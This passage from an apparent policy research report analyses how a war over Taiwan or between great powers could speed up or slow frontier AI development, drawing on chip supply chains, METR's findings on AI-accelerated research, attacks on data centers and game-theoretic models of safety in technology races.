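The table includes growth of 2.5 times a year because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at that rate. The leading labs' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the supply, but Epoch AI thinks they could become unable to keep increasing their share within a few years. After that, tripling their computing power would equal more than a year of growth, but it would be much harder to arrange because few chips would remain outside the leading labs.

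The calculation leaves out better methods, which let developers get more from the same compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods add another tripling every year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and a one-time tripling of the chips saves only about five months (ln 3 / ln 15 of a year). But researchers with more chips can test more ideas, so methods would improve faster too. A one-time gain moves development forward by some months, after which the old rate of growth resumes. To keep gaining time, a government would have to raise the supply of chips above its trend year after year, which would require new plants.

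### Diverting research to immediate uses

War can also slow long-term progress by pulling researchers into work that promises quick results. During World War II, OSRD favored projects that could affect that war, such as radar and better fuzes, and the armed forces took students out of the universities. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran OSRD, told the president in 1945 that about 150,000 more students would have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology if not for the war.

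Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied how OSRD's research affected American invention in the following decades. They linked data on every OSRD-funded invention to patent records, then compared places and technical fields that had received a lot of OSRD-funded research with those that had received little. The heavily funded ones grew faster after the war, with more patents, new high-tech firms and high-tech jobs. The effect lasted until at least the 1970s, long after OSRD had closed. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to researchers and firms gathering in the same places and building on earlier work. American invention as a whole also shifted toward the technologies that OSRD had funded.

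This is good evidence that a few years of urgent applied research can change what a country invents and where. It is weaker evidence about total progress, because a comparison between places cannot fully separate new invention, such as in electronics around Boston, from work that engineers would otherwise have done in another city or field. The study also does not measure how fast research went during the war, or what the same money would have achieved in peacetime. In their paper on the wartime model, Gross and Sampat warn against generalizing too far from World War II.

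For AI, the direction of wartime research may matter more than the total amount. Frontier AI development could speed up even as science as a whole slowed down, if governments counted it as war work. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that their decision would depend on how soon they expected the technology to be ready. American officials paid for the bomb because they thought it could be finished before the war ended. The German army gave up control of its uranium research in 1942 because it didn't expect the work to produce a weapon in time.

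A frontier model that developers expected to finish within a year would easily pass that test. A model that writes better code is also immediately useful for hacking and intelligence work, so military and civilian developers want much the same improvements. Diversion is a more serious problem for research into new methods, and for the people and chips that commanders would want to use to adapt existing models to drones or logistics.

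### Whether money or chips would be the tighter limit

By 2026 AI was doing a large part of AI research, so a wartime government might gain less by hiring scientists than the Manhattan Project did. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

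Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, growth was only 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

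Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labor this implies. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from training compute and from methods that use it more efficiently. If methods alone caused the doubling, they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving methods takes research labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods depends on the square root of each, so with the same compute, improving methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labor.

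Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which led Cotra to a rough final estimate of ten times as much labor. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this however many people it hired, because ten researchers get less done than one working ten times as fast. If Cotra is right, a government could not reproduce the speed-up by drafting physicists and programmers.

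Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the speed-up to chips. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If labor and compute both grew by the same factor, AI labor would account for 55 percent of their combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the speed-up to AI. The result depends on a plausible assumption about how Anthropic divided its compute.

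Greenblatt's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a wartime government could speed up software progress by adding labor or compute. Twice as much labor with the same compute would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and three times as much compute with the same labor would make it about 1.6 times as fast. Once AI systems do most of the research, extra chips would provide both labor and experiments, so tripling the chips could make progress up to three times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because many copies of a model would repeat one another's work.

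Chips look like a tighter limit than money in a large war. A government can approve funding in a week, but it can't buy chips until someone makes them or gives them up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding describes a company in peacetime that can keep adding compute, and it would not hold if the war cut off the supply of chips.

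Anthropic's speed-up also came without a war. If peacetime progress stays at double its old pace, a one-time gain from pooling chips would save only about half as many months as it would have before the speed-up.

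## How war could slow AI development

Extra money speeds up AI development only if there are chips to buy. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims, and a war there would reduce the supply to both the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Attacks on data centers, sabotage and lost trade could slow development further.

### What frontier AI needs from Taiwan

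An AI chip consists of several parts in one package. Companies such as Nvidia design the processor, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it in a chip factory, or fab. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), three companies supply stacks of fast memory, TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging, and contract manufacturers assemble the finished systems.

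| Step | Main suppliers | If a war closed Taiwan's factories |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia and other US companies | Work continues |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | New machines can go to other countries |
| Making the processor | TSMC, about 90% | Most output stops |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Most output continues if South Korea stays out of the war |
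| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Most output stops |
| Final assembly | Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron | Plants outside Taiwan continue |

The figure for TSMC's share of processors comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The same paper says that probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. The packaging figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of weak points in the supply chain. That study also says Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors of all kinds, but this figure appears to date from 2021. *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024) puts the share at about 90 percent.

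TSMC opened an advanced fab in Arizona in late 2024 and soon began making chips there for Nvidia. In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) noted that these chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. They thought the United States was unlikely to gain real independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. By December 2025, TSMC had moved up its plans to open another Arizona plant, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025).

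Intel also makes advanced chips in the United States, but on a much smaller scale. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* notes that many of TSMC's fabs can process orders of magnitude more wafers than Intel can with the most advanced printing machines. Samsung is the nearest substitute for TSMC, and in 2024 it was the only other company making the newest generations of chips.

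China has its own AI chips, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe them as slower and less efficient than those from Taiwan. Chinese companies also struggle to make AI chips in large numbers because US export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of the country.

If the plants outside Taiwan make about a tenth of the world's AI processors and keep running, a war over the island would cut supply by roughly 90 percent. The cut would be deeper if those plants relied on Taiwan for packaging.

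### How a war could stop production

An attacker could stop Taiwan's chip fabs without bombing them, because they depend on imported energy, machines from ASML and specialty chemicals from a handful of mostly Japanese suppliers. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, commercial ships avoided the area. The same month, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "not operable".

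Someone might also destroy the fabs to keep China from using them, as former US national security adviser Robert O'Brien has advocated. The Council on Foreign Relations replies that threatening to do so would not deter China, which wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would blow up its most important industry. They find it more plausible that Taiwan would quietly damage key equipment when close to defeat, and note that engineers could do so without orders.

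### How long a shortage might last

People often quote an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this estimate to argue that a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI progress. The post links to a report as its source but does not name the report or explain its method. A reply that seems to refer to the same report dates it to 2022. "Catch up" could mean matching TSMC's technology or matching its production volume, which would take longer.

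Other estimates are less optimistic. Collins and Erickson think replacement production lines would take at least two to three years to build, even in an emergency program, and that five years might be more realistic. Builders would have to recreate a supply chain spread over many countries and train a highly skilled workforce. The LessWrong post also cites a prediction that world output of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

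According to the reply that mentions 2022, the slowdown would now be smaller because the Arizona plant is running and the United States has begun to deal with its dependence on imported rare earth metals. This is a fair objection to estimates that assume the United States would start from nothing. But a few American plants can't quickly replace Taiwan's volume, and much of TSMC's expertise would be trapped on the island. If the fabs are destroyed, twenty months therefore looks closer to a best case than a central estimate.

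### What a shortage would cost

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, normally triples every year. If the stock is 1 when a war begins, the usual trend would take it to 6.24 after 20 months, of which 5.24 would be new chips. If the war cuts new supply to a tenth of that trend, only 0.52 arrives and the stock reaches 1.52, about a quarter of the trend level. The stock normally takes about 15 months to grow fourfold, so the world is about 15 months behind.

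If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and supply falls to a fraction *f* of trend for *T* years, the stock ends up below trend by a factor *R* = *g*^*T* / (1 + *f*(*g*^*T* − 1)). The delay is ln *R* / ln *g* years, by the same formula as for a sudden gain in compute.

| Normal yearly growth | Supply, compared with trend | Length of shortage | Stock below trend by a factor of | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
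| 3 times | 10% | 20 months | 4.1 | 15 months |
| 3 times | 25% | 20 months | 2.7 | 11 months |
| 3 times | 50% | 20 months | 1.7 | 6 months |
| 2.5 times | 10% | 20 months | 3.4 | 16 months |
| 4 times | 10% | 20 months | 5.3 | 14 months |
| 3 times | 10% | 6 months | 1.6 | 5 months |

The normal growth rate hardly affects the delay. The size of the cut matters much more, and a government could shrink the cut by ordering plants outside Taiwan to make AI processors instead of phone chips.

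Some of the example's assumptions are too optimistic. It sets supply at a tenth of trend, so the reduced supply still triples every year. If supply instead stayed at a tenth of its prewar level, the delay after 20 months would be 18 months, and after five years it would be more than four and a half years. The example also leaves out chips wearing out, which would matter more during a shortage because most of the stock would be old.

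After the shortage, the delay could shrink or grow, depending on whether the fabs survived. If they did and production immediately returned to its prewar trend, the delay would shrink to about three months after a year. If companies had to rebuild the fabs and production restarted at its prewar level, the delay would grow toward 20 months and stay there.

Extra spending could do little to end the chip shortage sooner. TSMC spent nearly $240 billion on new capacity over ten years, and the world spends about four times that on AI infrastructure in one year. Governments could therefore afford to replace the fabs, but they would have to wait for buildings, machines from one Dutch company, and workers trained to run them.

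Developers would keep finding better methods during the shortage. The earlier illustration assumed that these normally triple what developers can do with the same chips each year. If that rate held, developers would lose about eight months of progress to a fourfold shortage of chips, instead of 15.

The chip shortage would probably slow the improvement of AI methods, because researchers need chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, methods would be improving at about half the normal rate by the end of the 20 months, even if the amount of research labor stayed the same. The total delay would then be about ten months. If AI systems did all the research, the shortage would also reduce the amount of research labor, and the delay would be closer to 13 months.

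### Attacks on data centers and other losses

The 2026 war with Iran provided the first clear evidence of what attacks can do to commercial data centers. Amazon's cloud division confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates (Fortune, March 3, 2026). Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to equipment.

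A few cheap drones put expensive Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain out of service for more than six months, which is longer than many wars last. Amazon said at that point that it could not restore one of its three zones in the Emirates (a zone is a group of data centers that customers use together). Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region was also effectively offline.

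The strikes may also have discouraged investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned complex in the Emirates that would draw five gigawatts of power. By September it still hadn't signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by MSN, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The story doesn't establish that the attacks caused the delay.

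There is no sign that the damage slowed frontier AI, which continued to speed up that year. The chips in data centers are spread over many sites, whereas AI chip production relies on fewer than 20 fabs, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In the example above, destroying a tenth of the world's AI chips would undo about one month of growth, and destroying half would undo less than eight months. An attack on a lab's largest training site could harm that lab much more, especially if it had nowhere else to train its next model.

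In a war with China, American data centers would be far from the fighting but exposed to hackers and saboteurs. A reply to the LessWrong post argues that China could offer bounties for sabotage inside the United States, and that the damage could quickly become catastrophic. The post's author agrees that the country is very vulnerable but hopes that fear of retaliation would restrain China. Power lines and substations are easier targets than guarded computer halls, and the chips cannot run without electricity. Neither commenter offers much evidence about how long such attacks would stop AI work.

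Lost trade would also slow production outside Taiwan. China restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets in 2025, even in peacetime, and would presumably stop them altogether in a war. If the fighting spread to South Korea, it would threaten most of the world's production of fast memory as well as Samsung's fabs. AI chips need that memory, so a plant in Arizona could not make up for its loss.

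Losing foreign researchers would probably matter less than losing chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that China has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. War would cut American labs off from these researchers' published work and make it hard to hire them. That would slow the development of new methods, but AI systems could do some of the missing work if there were enough chips to run them.

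Armed forces would also want chips to run existing models for intelligence, planning and cyber operations. A lab would lose about three months of growth if they took a quarter of the chips it used for research and training, and nearly eight months if they took half. A government that considered new models essential could spare the labs by taking chips from online shopping, advertising and consumer chatbots first.

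Companies would also have less money. Collins and Erickson quote the investor Kenneth Griffin's estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce US GDP by 5 to 10 percent. A slump of that size would reduce private spending on AI, though this would add little to the delay while chips were scarce.

### Which side would fall further behind

A war can slow AI development in both the United States and China and still change which country leads, or by how much. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the American lead rests largely on better access to Taiwanese chips, so China might gain from a war that cut off everyone's supply. They still expect political aims to matter most in any Chinese decision to attack. China's AI-related incentive to attack would weaken as American chip plants became able to operate without Taiwan.

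The effect on the American lead depends on how much each side relies on Taiwan for chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has ten times as many AI chips as China and that both stocks normally triple each year. The American lead is then about 25 months. If US supply falls to a tenth of its trend for 20 months while Chinese factories keep to theirs, the lead shrinks to about 10 months. If China also loses half its new supply because it had been buying or smuggling foreign chips, the lead shrinks to about 16 months. If both sides lose the same share of new supply, the lead doesn't change.

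The LessWrong post tentatively predicts that the United States would keep much of its advantage. The US would still have the Arizona plant, Intel and a larger stock of chips, and it would stop selling chips to China. China would keep its own factories, and the US could hardly shut them down without bombing them. If the war also closed South Korea's fabs, China would become the world's largest chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. Most of China's chips would be older designs, so its share of all chips would overstate its position in AI.

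China would gain most if it got TSMC intact. Collins and Erickson describe how China might blockade Taiwan and offer to lift the blockade in return for control of the company. It could then reserve the best chips for its own firms, or sell them abroad with political conditions attached. But the fabs would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and willing Taiwanese engineers, so China could easily get much less from the takeover than it hoped.

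In another reply to the post, a commenter expects that an invasion would lead the US government to merge the country's AI companies. The commenter also raises the possibility that the two countries would end up with roughly equal compute and then race. A narrower lead could make each side less willing to pause for safety, even if both were developing AI more slowly than before.

### When slowing would outweigh acceleration

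Tense rivalry and limited wars far from Taiwan leave the main chip supply intact, so they are unlikely to slow frontier AI much. They may not speed it up much either. Anthropic's models improved unusually fast in the year of the Iran war, but METR attributed most of the gain to AI doing more of the research.

A blockade of Taiwan that ended without destroying the fabs would cause a sharp but mostly temporary delay. After six months with a tenth of the normal chip supply, the world would be about five months behind. If production then returned to its old trend, the remaining delay a year later would be less than two months. Extra government spending prompted by the blockade could make up for that.

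A long war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs would probably slow AI overall, but a government project might move faster at first. Pooling the leading labs' chips could immediately give one project about three times the largest lab's compute, while the chip shortage would build up gradually. In the example, the project would have more compute for about the first 15 months than the largest lab would have had in peacetime, and less after that. If the armed forces took a third of the chips, the advantage would last about nine months.

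A war over Taiwan could bring transformative AI sooner if developers were within about a year of completing it when the war began. If they were further away, the war would more likely delay it, and by years if the fabs took five years to replace.

A great-power war that spares Taiwan, such as one between the United States and Russia in Europe, is more likely to speed up AI development. Governments could use extra public money to buy more chips, because Taiwan's fabs would keep producing them. Such a war could still limit new chip production if it reached the Netherlands, where ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, is based.

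A war between the United States and China would probably involve Taiwan, and it is more likely to slow AI development over several years than to speed it up. This will become less certain as more chip plants open outside Taiwan. If American factories could make and package a quarter of the world's AI chips, the 20-month shortage would delay development by 11 months instead of 15, and a pooled project could make up all 11.

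## What models of technology races say about safety in wartime

Whether a war sped up AI development or slowed it down, it could change how hostile the leading countries were to each other and how far apart they were in AI. Economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to study whether such changes make rivals more or less careful. Their models can show which changes would lead rivals to cut safety, and why, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of a disaster, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them.

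### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

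A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can either let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower, or win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*. The follower does better by cutting safety if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

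The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

In this model, the chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of the leader's lead to the enmity between rivals, so halving the lead raises the risk as much as doubling the enmity. To keep the chance of disaster below 10 percent, the lead must be more than nine-tenths of the enmity.

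Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, which would mean that a team prefers a disaster to its rival's victory, as some leaders at war might. With two teams, enmity above 1 would not push the leader's safety below *d*, because the follower can do no more than drop all its precautions.

### What a war would change in the model

A war would almost certainly raise enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that enmity can be high because the states are already rivals or because the technology would make the winner much stronger than the loser. A war would intensify the rivalry and make any military advantage matter more.

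The lead might shrink, as in the earlier illustration where a chip shortage cut the American lead from 25 months to 10. If the lead in the model shrank by the same proportion, a leader already cutting corners would have only two-fifths as much safety as before. Sabotage could also change the lead. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that in a simple game between the United States and China, the two end up sabotaging each other, although they would grow fastest by cooperating.

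Other wartime changes could reduce the danger. If governments merged companies, fewer teams would compete. If they also hid their work, each team would know less about its rivals, which Armstrong and colleagues find often makes teams safer. In their model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, even its own. Under wartime secrecy, teams would still know their own capability, because they can see their own results, but they would no longer know their rivals'. This change lowers the risk when enmity is high and capability matters a lot, because a leading team won't cut safety in response to a close rival it can't see. It can raise the risk when enmity is low and capability matters little.

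We can see the combined effect by putting wartime changes into the paper's formulas one at a time. The formulas average over many possible races, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is larger, capability matters more and teams gain less by cutting safety.

| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Each team knows | Risk if μ = 1.5 | Risk if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
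| Before the war | 5 | 0.4 | All capabilities | 47% | 39% |
| Enmity rises | 5 | 1 | All capabilities | 75% | 67% |
| Teams merge | 2 | 1 | All capabilities | 52% | 42% |
| Secrecy spreads | 2 | 1 | Only its own | 50% | 33% |

With μ at 1.5, the war raises the risk slightly, from 47 to 50 percent, but with μ at 2 it lowers the risk from 39 to 33 percent. The model therefore doesn't show whether war makes a race more dangerous.

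Mergers account for most of the change in risk in this example. If five teams kept racing, secrecy would lower the risk by less than one percentage point in either column. The example also leaves out any narrowing of the lead. It uses the same level of enmity for every pair of teams, but two American companies probably mind losing to each other much less than losing to China.

### What later models change

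In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to raise a team's chance of winning.

The effect of secrecy also depends on how decisive the race is. If states know each other's capabilities, those far behind can see that cutting corners on safety is pointless, but close rivals cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge increases the overall danger only in very decisive races. They expect races to be less decisive early in research, when nobody knows which methods will work. Secrecy would therefore do more harm if a war began years before transformative AI than if developers were nearly finished.

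Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the cost of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. The United States kept building missiles anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The example shows that a state can race against a lead that doesn't exist, but it is weaker evidence about safety because it doesn't cover how carefully the United States built its missiles.

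Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 in the basic model, the follower's safety falls from 0.45 at an enmity of 0.4 to zero at an enmity of 1. This drop matters a great deal if both sides are testing dangerous systems, but not if only the winner's AI is dangerous. When both sides' systems are dangerous, each side also has less reason to be careful, because its own caution prevents only part of the risk.

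*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which, in each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. In the model, greater enmity never makes the race safer. But a close race can be safer than an unequal one, which seems to contradict the *d*/*e* rule. A hostile state that is behind but can still win may gamble on a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a safer version.

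That benefit depends on the follower learning more. If a chip shortage narrowed the lead by holding back the United States, China's developers would not understand their systems any better, so the result gives little reason to welcome a narrower lead in a war over Taiwan.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid using their most powerful version while it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance to just under 17 percent, they use that version at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they are more likely to be using the dangerous version already. Safety research could therefore be more reliably useful during a war than before it.

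Two models from 2026 describe when rivals can hold each other back. The newer one, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, unrestrained racing is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to the United States and China.

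Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Let *g* be the speed of safety research, as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If the rate of disaster is the same however far development gets ahead of safety research, lasting restraint is impossible when that rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and unrestrained racing is unstable when it is above (1 − *g*)α. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a rate of 0.9 allows either outcome. If war made progress matter twice as much to both sides, α and β would double, the limits would rise to 1 and 2, and a rate of 0.9 would rule out lasting restraint.

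In this model, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues get a different result because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and never react to each other. The newer result matters more while there is still some restraint to lose, as in a tense rivalry or at the start of a war, than when both sides are already racing as fast as they can.

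*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that are each unsure whether the other would ever stop. If each firm has little enough trust that its rival would stop, both race until disaster in every stable outcome of the model. War would make such trust very hard to maintain.

### Whether one winner would take everything

These models treat AI as a contest that someone wins. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. He reasons that a state could not rehearse a strike meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and that the enemy could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion, so losing would be much less bad than a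 global disaster.

An article in Lawfare argues that competition in military AI has no end point and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the contest as a long effort to spread AI rather than a short race to AGI. A country that can do well by coming second may even gain by waiting. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that firms sometimes delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

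These are good reasons to doubt the models in peacetime, but they are weaker in war. A country that expects to lose within a year cannot wait to copy its enemy's system. Leaders may also be wrong about what AI can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. If both governments thought that AI would decide the war, they would have the incentive to cut safety that the models describe, even if Fearon were correct.

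### Whether leaders would know the risk

In the basic model, every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, but in practice officials disagree about whether the danger exists. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported that current and former White House insiders considered losing the technological lead to China a bigger danger than losing control of AI. The government has since paid more attention to safety. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits, but it contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

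Knowing the risk might not stop a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter racers at all.

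That conclusion fits a state that believes its enemy will go ahead regardless, but it is too strong as a general rule. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's own choice affects the danger, so a high enough risk makes the firm slow down. A government at war would have to decide which situation it was in, probably with poor information about the enemy's work.

### Weapons that work

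A common reply to the race models is that armies want weapons that work, so military developers would have to take safety seriously. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* similarly argues that AI teams in general need some safety to be effective in the real world. If so, making AI safer doesn't always slow development. A targeting system that hits the wrong vehicles wastes ammunition and kills friendly troops, so fixing it helps its owner win.

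This is a good argument about reliability in everyday use, but it is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Stafford and colleagues model the two as separate outcomes: a new weapon can simply fail, in which case the race continues, or it can cause a disaster that harms both sides.

Soldiers also learn about the two kinds of failure at different rates. A unit will notice within days if a system goes wrong once in 20 uses. But a system that causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 without one. Commanders could then reasonably call it reliable and use it more widely. Over 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 percent.

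Making a weapon more dependable in battle can make a catastrophe more likely. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made the weapons more likely to be available when commanders wanted them, even if communications failed, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war. An AI system that keeps working when it loses contact with its operators involves a similar tradeoff, because the operators can't stop it if it makes a mistake.

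Some research improves both safety and military usefulness. A model that reliably follows its operators' instructions is more useful in battle and less likely to escape their control, so armed forces would have good reason to fund that research even in a hurry. They would have less reason to fund months of tests for a failure that no one has seen, and those are the tests most likely to be dropped in a race.

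### Whether one government project would be more careful

Some people argue that a single government project would be more careful than several racing companies, and the models partly support this. In the example above, with μ at 1.5, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 75 to 52 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that as more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, adds that when there are few competitors, giving each one more resources can improve safety. A wartime government that merged companies and gave them more money could therefore make them safer, at least in this model.

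But companies can slow down without merging. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all limit the share of compute they spend on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, so the comparison is only an illustration. If only one lab adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

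A single American project would still be racing China. If war raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, the leader would need a lead two and a half times as large to stay as safe as before. Pooling American chips would not extend the lead that much. In the earlier illustration, tripling one project's compute would add about 12 months to the American lead, making it only about one and a half times as large. China could also pool its chips.

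Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project designed for safety could make private competitors more cautious. But a government at war would probably design its project to win. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a project without enough caution and security may do more damage to national security.

Even without a rival, a wartime project might hurry to end the war sooner. By Gan's numbers, one more month of delay at racing speed would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 percent to about 27 percent. A project with no competitor would go just as fast only if its leaders thought finishing a month earlier was worth giving up those two percentage points. Leaders who believed the numbers would probably refuse that trade, even during a terrible war, but those who thought the danger was a tenth as large would believe they were giving up less than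 one point and might accept it.

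## How safely wartime technology programs were run

In the race models, rivals give up safety whenever it would make them lose the race. The people who ran real wartime programs were very careful about some dangers and careless about others. One hypothesis is that people running such programs guard against failures that would stop the program and neglect harms that fall on others or appear late. Several of the best-documented cases come from the Manhattan Project.

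### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met at Berkeley to study bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an atomic bomb would create temperatures never before reached on Earth, and asked whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

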